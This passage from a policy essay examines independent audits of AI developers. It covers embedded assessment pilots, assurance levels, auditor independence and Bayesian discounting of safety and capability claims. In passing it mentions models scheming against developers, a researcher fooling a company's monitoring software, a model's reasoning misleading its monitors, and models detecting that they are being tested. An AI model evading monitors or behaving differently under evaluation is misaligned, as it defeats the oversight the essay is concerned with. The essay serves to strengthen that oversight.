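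METR's two critical reports are evidence that these ties don't keep it from publishing bad news. But they don't resolve Gyges's point about power. Anthropic has compared embedded assessors to the examiners who work inside banks. Those examiners represent a regulator that can order a bank to change, and the bank cannot send them away. METR can only publish, and it depends on Anthropic for continued access.

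### The pilots at OpenAI

On September 12, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Two months later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company announced narrower agreements with four organizations: METR; Apollo Research, which studies whether models scheme against their developers; Transluce, a nonprofit research lab; and Goodfire, a company that analyzes what happens inside models.

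Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms of the assessment in unusual detail. Transluce staff, whom OpenAI has to approve, will spend six weeks reviewing how well the company's internal tests detect problems such as deception. They can see a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only in-house, and the models' unedited chains of thought. Transluce takes no fee, and OpenAI covers the computing costs.

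Transluce is not allowed to publish results about in-house models, and OpenAI can request redactions of other confidential information. The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report, but a government relying on the public version would not see the results about in-house models, which are the hardest for outsiders to examine. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It will publish which requests for further access OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

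Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project, in which a team of six works inside OpenAI for four months. The team will examine whether training encourages models to undermine controls, and whether any models have tried to do so while OpenAI's own staff were using them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's terms for publishing, which let OpenAI request redactions to protect confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable.

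A stricter rule covers what employees say in conversation. Suppose an engineer mentions that someone switched off a monitoring system for a week. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, for example from system records. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumors, but it also gives the company some control over evidence that exists only in its employees' memories.

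METR's first task at OpenAI is to look for misbehavior during the company's largest training run of its kind, including failures that OpenAI's own tests may have missed. METR sets its own priorities within that run. Goodfire's work is less like an audit because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz compares it to contract work.

Critics focused on the difference between these terms and Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seemed free to talk to employees. Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance.

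OpenAI replied that embedded assessment has no established standards, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. Transluce has agreed in principle to a broader assessment in early 2027, which will be an early test of that expectation.

### Four levels of assurance

Access as uneven as this makes it hard to know what the word "audited" means. Brundage and colleagues proposed their four AI Assurance Levels to make the differences visible:

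- **Level 1** is the best of current practice as of January 2026. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can mostly judge the properties of a particular system. The researchers recommend this as a minimum for advanced AI developers in general.
- **Level 2** gives the auditor more non-public information and requires less reliance on the company's statements. It also covers risks across the company. The researchers recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
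- **Level 3** takes fewer of the company's assumptions for granted and examines more of its systems and procedures.
- **Level 4** lets the auditor rule out deception serious enough to change the conclusions.

A company might claim that none of its unreleased models has tried to escape monitoring. To check this, a level 1 auditor might test one model and read the incident reports the company supplied. At level 2, the auditor might also interview staff and search the monitoring records. At level 4, the auditor would have to establish that the company had not deleted records or secretly run another model. Brundage and colleagues want researchers to develop ways of doing this without exposing trade secrets.

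METR's November assessment has some features of level 2, because METR's staff saw a lot of private evidence, but it covered one question instead of the whole company. Transluce's pilot appears closer to level 1. Neither organization has the means to rule out a determined deception, so an official who suspects one should give little weight to a report that doesn't mention it.

The proposal's contributors include staff from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could all gain work or influence if audits became routine. That interest is a reason to examine the case for more auditing carefully, but it does not make a common scale less useful.

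### Who should hire the auditor

Illinois lets AI developers choose their own auditors. A developer can pick an auditor who understands its systems and require them to sign a confidentiality agreement, and taxpayers do not have to pay. But auditors who want to be hired again may be lenient, and developers can look for an auditor who will be.

Anthropic's agreement with Accenture illustrates the problem. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic said that both firms expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for embedded evaluation. According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026), Anthropic will fund the evaluations directly, although it said that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

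A month later, Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not depend financially or operationally on the company they evaluate. Accenture is large enough that Anthropic's fees would be a small part of its income, but a firm that has built much of its work around Claude could still find it awkward to report that Claude is unsafe. Illinois's ban on financial interests might not cover this kind of dependence, since a customer can rely on a developer without owning any of it.

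Brundage and colleagues would keep private auditors but add a body to supervise them, modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. The AI body would set standards with government approval and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They also propose public disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms and waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors.

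Supporters of licensing private auditors argue that governments alone lack the expertise, staff and flexibility to audit fast-changing systems. Licensing could draw on private experts while making them answerable to someone other than their client. But a licensing body needs standards to enforce, and the field has barely begun to write them. If the body adopts weak standards early, auditors could end up checking only paperwork. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports doubts about both the science of evaluation and the independence of evaluators.

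Public auditors would not depend on clients, and the law could give them access that a company could not withdraw. They could also see secrets that a developer would never show a private firm that also works for other AI companies. But governments would have to compete for specialists with some of the best-paying companies in the world. Public auditors are also exposed to politics, as the 2025 cuts to the Pentagon's test office showed, and a government that buys AI for its own military may not want to hear that the product is unsafe.

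All three approaches must draw on the same small group of experts. Waiting periods would make the shortage worse at first, because many of the people who know how to examine an advanced model have recently worked for a company that builds one. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditing organizations form partnerships to cover the skills they need. If several developers share an auditor, its blind spots could affect all of them.

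Any of these systems might work better if whoever pays the auditor doesn't also choose the auditor. In Gujarat, India, factories had to hire and pay their own pollution auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment run with the state regulator. At a randomly chosen group of factories, the experiment assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other people repeat some of the measurements.

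Auditors under the new arrangement falsely passed far fewer factories, and the factories they audited then reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from the central pool. Pollution is also much easier to remeasure than the risk from an AI model, and the repeat measurements may be why the auditors were honest.

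## What a discount on an AI claim would look like

Even an honest auditor makes mistakes, so an official still has to decide how far to believe a claim after an audit. The official can calculate this with Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory. The rule starts with the chance that the claim was wrong before the audit, then adjusts it according to how well the audit separates wrong claims from sound ones.

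### From a warning to a probability

The arithmetic is simplest with odds. A claim with a 75 percent chance of being wrong has odds of 3, because it is three times as likely to be wrong as right. The rule is:

odds after the check = odds before the check × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the share of wrong claims that get a particular result, divided by the share of sound claims that get it. If a check flags 60 percent of wrong claims and 60 percent of sound ones, the ratio is 1 and a flag doesn't help distinguish wrong claims from sound ones.

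The 25 weapon programs that McNicol and colleagues scored are a real example. Here a service's estimate counts as wrong if the researchers judged it to be too low, and as flagged if the outside estimate was more than 10 percent higher.

| | Service estimate too low | Service estimate not too low |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 6 | 2 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 15 |
| **Total** | **8** | **17** |

Outside analysts flagged 6 of the 8 wrong estimates and 2 of the other 17. A flag therefore multiplies the odds that an estimate is wrong by (6/8) ÷ (2/17), or about 6.4. The absence of a flag multiplies them by (2/8) ÷ (15/17), or about 0.28.

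Suppose an official thinks a new estimate has a 50 percent chance of being too low, or odds of 1. A flag raises the odds to 6.4 and the chance to 86 percent (6.4 ÷ 7.4). Without a flag, the odds fall to 0.28 and the chance to 22 percent.

The 50 percent is only an illustration. A more realistic starting point comes from the Pentagon's cost records for 138 programs approved between fiscal 1970 and 1997, which McNicol and colleagues also used. Procurement costs grew by at least 25 percent on 40 of them, or 29 percent. The same flag leads to very different conclusions from different starting points:

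| Chance of a wrong claim before the check | After a flag | After no flag |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41% | 3% |
| 29% | 72% | 10% |
| 50% | 86% | 22% |
| 80% | 96% | 53% |

An official who ignores how often claims are wrong to begin with can badly misread the result of a check. When only one claim in ten is wrong, most flagged claims are sound. A claim that passes is still probably wrong if four in five claims are wrong to begin with.

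### How little 25 programs can establish

The multipliers are much less certain than they look. *%diag_test* (Muthusi, Young and colleagues, 2025) describes an exact method for judging medical tests on small samples. By that method, the true share of wrong estimates that analysts would flag could be anywhere from 35 to 97 percent, and the true share of sound estimates they would flag could be from 1 to 36 percent.

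By a standard approximation, the multiplier could be anywhere from 1.6 to 25 for a flag, and from 0.08 to 0.95 for no flag. Starting from 50 percent, the chance could therefore rise to between 62 and 96 percent with a flag, or fall to between 8 and 49 percent without one.

Those ranges assume that the researchers scored every program correctly. But they had relied on judgment for four of the six correct flags, and had excused four large overruns among the unflagged programs. Different choices weaken the result:

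| Scoring | Flag multiplies odds by | No flag multiplies odds by | A 50% chance becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| As the researchers scored them | 6.4 | 0.28 | 86% or 22% |
| Excused overruns count as wrong estimates | 3.3 | 0.59 | 76% or 37% |
| Programs flagged and scored by judgment left out | 4.3 | 0.57 | 81% or 36% |
| Both changes | 1.6 | 0.89 | 62% or 47% |

Under the harshest scoring, the outside estimate hardly helps. McNicol and colleagues themselves called their results "indicative, not definitive".

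Nobody has published similar counts for AI, and an official shouldn't apply the 6.4 from weapons to AI claims. The rule is still useful because it makes the official ask how likely the check was to give the same result if the claim were false. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's August risk report. They would probably have agreed with the report's reasoning whether or not the hacking incidents had happened, so on that point their agreement had a likelihood ratio close to 1.

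### Six steps for weighing a claim

A regulator who lacks reliable numbers can still follow the same reasoning:

1. **Identify the claim.** "The risk is low" usually bundles several claims together. The section on misalignment in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rests on eight main claims, including that models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that the company has considered enough ways for things to go wrong. A regulator may accept some and doubt others.
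2. **Ask which way the claimant gains.** The discount should run against that interest, so it lowers a high score for programming but raises a low score for dangerous abilities.
3. **Find a reference class.** The past claims should resemble the new one in subject and in how the company reached it. If there are too few, the regulator should record that the base rate is unknown instead of inventing one.
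4. **Ask how far the company has demonstrated the system.** A safeguard can work in a test and be switched off in use. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the company's filters against biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations for 11 months. Testing the filters alone would not have revealed this.
5. **Weigh the checker's access and independence.** The regulator needs to know what the checker saw, who supplied it and who could change the published findings.
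6. **Decide what evidence would remove the discount.** Naming it in advance gives the company a way to earn more trust, and makes it harder for the regulator to keep moving the standard.

The fifth step can change how readers interpret a system card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that "external testing" by METR was consistent with the company's view that the risk from automated AI research was low. But METR (2026) based its assessment mainly on background knowledge and information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview. It also ran a small number of its own tests during 10 business days of access.

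METR's assessment was still useful, since its staff could notice mistakes in Anthropic's reasoning. But the two assessments shared much of their evidence, so a regulator couldn't treat them as independent checks and multiply the odds twice. If Anthropic's benchmark scores were misleading, both assessments could have been wrong.

### Weighing a capability claim

Suppose a government agency wants to move an old benefits system to modern software. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that, before their release, the models helped the company's engineers complete "otherwise-infeasible software migrations". Fable and Mythos use the same underlying model, but Fable has stricter safeguards and is available to everyone.

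The agency needs to separate what happened at Anthropic from what would happen in its own offices. Anthropic gains if customers assume the two are alike. The company's engineers know the model unusually well, much like the "golden crews" in the Pentagon's tests. On the Pentagon's readiness scale, the model has worked in a stand-in setting but not yet in the one where the agency would use it.

The closest reference class suggests only a small discount on the company's published scores, because seven developers' scores on GPQA Diamond differed little from Epoch AI's. That comparison is a poor guide to long, messy projects, where CAISI found larger gaps between models that scored similarly on public tests. The agency therefore has better grounds for believing that the model is strong than that it can handle this migration.

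METR (2026) supports the general claim. It judged Mythos 5.2 "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks", meaning tasks with easily checked results. METR took no payment, but Anthropic could review and edit the text, and METR relied partly on information from the company. Its main test involved training a small language model efficiently, which has little in common with moving benefits records.

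A trial on a copy of part of the agency's own system would be much better evidence. The agency's usual staff should run it, using hidden tests that compare the new software's payments with the old system's. Suppose the agency initially estimates a 40 percent chance that the model is unsuitable, and that an unsuitable model would pass the trial 10 percent of the time and a suitable one 80 percent of the time.

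If the model passes, the likelihood ratio is 0.1 ÷ 0.8, or 0.125, and the chance that it is unsuitable falls from 40 to about 8 percent. If it fails, the ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.2, or 4.5, and the chance rises to 75 percent. To decide whether the trial is worth paying for, the agency can compare its cost with the cost of a failed migration.

US federal agencies already have to do some of this. Ho and colleagues describe White House rules from 2025 that require agencies to test "high-impact" AI before use, in conditions that reflect the real world, and to make sure that contracts don't prevent such testing.

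Other claims in Anthropic's announcement need a different discount. The company reports that the model formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Anyone can verify the proof with a proof checker, without trusting Anthropic, but verifying the time requires the company's records.

### Weighing a claim that risk is low

In February 2026 Anthropic judged that neither Claude Opus 4.6 nor any weaker Anthropic model posed more than a very small risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. The claim would reassure regulators, so the company has an incentive to understate the risk.

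Anthropic's other risk ratings are almost no help as a reference class. They are a few judgments by one company about related but different dangers, and no outcome has shown which were right.

Anthropic's main evidence was its survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains why the answers could not support a judgment of "very low". The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent.

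An employee would have picked that answer whether they thought the chance was 1 percent or 40 percent, so the answer has a likelihood ratio of about 1 for distinguishing a remote risk from a substantial one. A larger survey with the same options would have had the same problem.

Five of the 16 employees had initially given a different answer. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify what they meant, and reported that they had misunderstood the threshold or become more pessimistic about the model's abilities. It then said that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But METR pointed out that one of the five had never directly answered the question.

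METR saw no sign of strong pressure on the five, although it read only summaries of the conversations. Following up only the worrying answers can still bias a survey, because reassuring answers that are wrong go uncorrected. Employees could also read in the survey's title and introduction that Anthropic wanted to use it to decide whether the model had reached a danger level.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. Poor evidence for a claim is a reason to look for better evidence, and in this case there was some. METR's own tests suggested the risk was very low, and people had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of research.

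A regulator could therefore accept the conclusion for Opus 4.6 but refuse to extend it to stronger models, which Anthropic's report did not cover. To remove the discount for the next model, Anthropic could add an answer such as "below 1 percent" to its employee survey, survey more employees and treat them all alike. METR also suggested tracking more direct signs of faster progress, such as how efficiently the company's training methods use computing power.

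Tests of the model would help only if it failed some of them. METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities.

Later evidence justified limiting the claim to older models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic set that threshold at a doubling of the pace of progress, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

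### Where the weapons comparison fails

Nobody can fill in the table's four boxes for claims that risk is low, because safety has no figure comparable to a weapon program's final cost.

Rare disasters also make averages much less useful. Suppose 100 similar models each run for a year without a catastrophe. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, the true risk could still be as high as 3 percent per model per year (1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03). A budget office can set money aside for the average overrun and let cheap programs offset expensive ones, but 99 safe models can't offset one that kills thousands of people.

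For such claims, a regulator has to consider the size of the harm as well as its probability. A precaution that costs $1 billion and would prevent a $100 billion disaster is worth taking once the chance of the disaster exceeds 1 percent. If discounting the company's claim raises the estimated risk from 0.5 to 2 percent, the decision changes, even though the regulator still thinks the company is almost certainly right.

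The Pentagon also has the advantage of being the customer, so it can refuse to fund a program when it doubts a claim. An AI company can keep going with money from investors and other customers. Regulators have only the powers the law gives them, and many can act only after a violation. A government that buys AI has a customer's power too, and Brundage and colleagues want it to require audits for systems used in areas such as health and defense.

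AI models also change too quickly for a check modeled on weapons reviews. METR published assessments of Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 within five months. Its observations about Mythos 5.2 dated from September 23 and concerned an early version, but they didn't appear until November. By then, METR had published a fuller assessment based on much more internal information. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks.

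One response, described in METR's *Progress Report March* (2026), is to assess a whole company periodically instead of each model at its release. This covers models the company uses only in-house and practices that continue from one model to the next. During the first such assessment, a METR researcher working inside Anthropic disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort, exposing a weakness that no benchmark score would have revealed.

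Finally, an AI model, unlike a missile, can detect signs that it is being tested. A regulator therefore also needs a measure of what Cheema calls "evaluation invariance", or how consistently a model behaves whether or not it detects such signs.

The comparison is still very useful for claims that outsiders can eventually score, such as how well a model programs or whether a company ran the tests it promised. In both fields, the claimant knows more than the official and gains from being believed, and checkers need enough staff and data to disagree. AI's speed helps, because a regulator could score several rounds of predictions in the time it takes to score one for a weapon program.

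### Aviation and financial auditing as alternatives

Aviation handles rare disasters better. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new airliner's design before airlines can carry passengers in it, so the manufacturer has to prove its case to a regulator that can refuse approval. Engineers commonly work to a limit of one in a billion flight hours for failures that would destroy the aircraft.

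Engineers can't test an airliner for a billion hours, so they measure how often its parts fail and calculate the risk of a fatal combination. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. When an accident happens, a separate agency investigates it and publishes the causes, so every manufacturer can learn from it.

An AI regulator could copy the power to refuse and the independent investigations fairly directly. The calculation is harder to copy, because it depends on known failure rates and on parts that fail independently. An AI model and the AI that monitors it may make the same mistake, as happened when Mythos 5's reasoning led some monitors to treat a real attack as a simulation.

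Aviation also shows that legal power is not enough if the regulator depends on the company for information. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the flight-control software involved in the crashes.

Financial auditing fits AI more closely. A large company's finances change constantly and include secrets, yet investors rely on an outside auditor's annual opinion of them. Brundage and colleagues propose similar audits for AI, with regular in-depth reviews of slow-changing matters such as management, extra reviews after a major release or incident, and automated monitoring in between. Auditors would examine the whole company, because a model that looks safe in isolation can be dangerous if the company guards it badly.

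But a financial auditor can check the accounts against bank statements and invoices, using rules that accountants have refined for generations, while nothing equivalent can confirm that a model has no hidden dangerous ability. The client also usually pays the auditor, which creates the conflict of interest that the Gujarat experiment tried to remove.

Aviation is a better guide than defense for deciding whether to allow a dangerous model at all, and financial auditing is a better guide for routine checks on a company. Defense is most useful for working out how much to believe a claim, because its auditors have counted how many wrong promises a check caught and how many it missed. A regulator could use all three without assuming that AI models are like weapons.

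### Honest firms and inflated claims

Applying the same discount to every company would be unfair to the careful ones. Suppose two companies make the same number of claims, and 10 percent of the first company's claims prove wrong, compared with 50 percent of the second's. A regulator who pools their records will start by expecting 30 percent of each company's claims to be wrong.

A check partly corrects this. With the multipliers from the weapons data, a claim that passes falls from 30 to 11 percent. But if the regulator had used the careful company's own record, the same claim would have fallen from 10 to 3 percent. Regulators should therefore move from a common discount to one based on each company's record as evidence builds up, and keep separate records for different kinds of claims.

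New companies would still start at a disadvantage, and smaller ones may struggle to pay for the tests that would remove it. Public funding for some tests would help. Regulators could also reserve expensive checks for claims where a mistake would do serious harm, rather than investigate a small exaggeration about a writing assistant.

A known discount can also encourage companies to inflate their claims, just as a fixed allowance encourages managers to lower their cost estimates. If a regulator took five points off every benchmark score, a company could regain them by choosing a more favorable test setup. Honest companies would lose five points unless they did the same.

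It is safer to trust a company's score less until a test the company doesn't control confirms it. Part of that test should stay secret, as with CAISI's PortBench, or companies may train their models to pass it. If the test shows that the score was inflated, the regulator can also give the company's next claim less weight.

That threat doesn't work for a rating such as "very low", which nobody can score. Regulators can instead ask for a probability range, the evidence behind it and the specific findings that would make the company withdraw the claim. If a company won't name any such finding, regulators should give its rating little weight.
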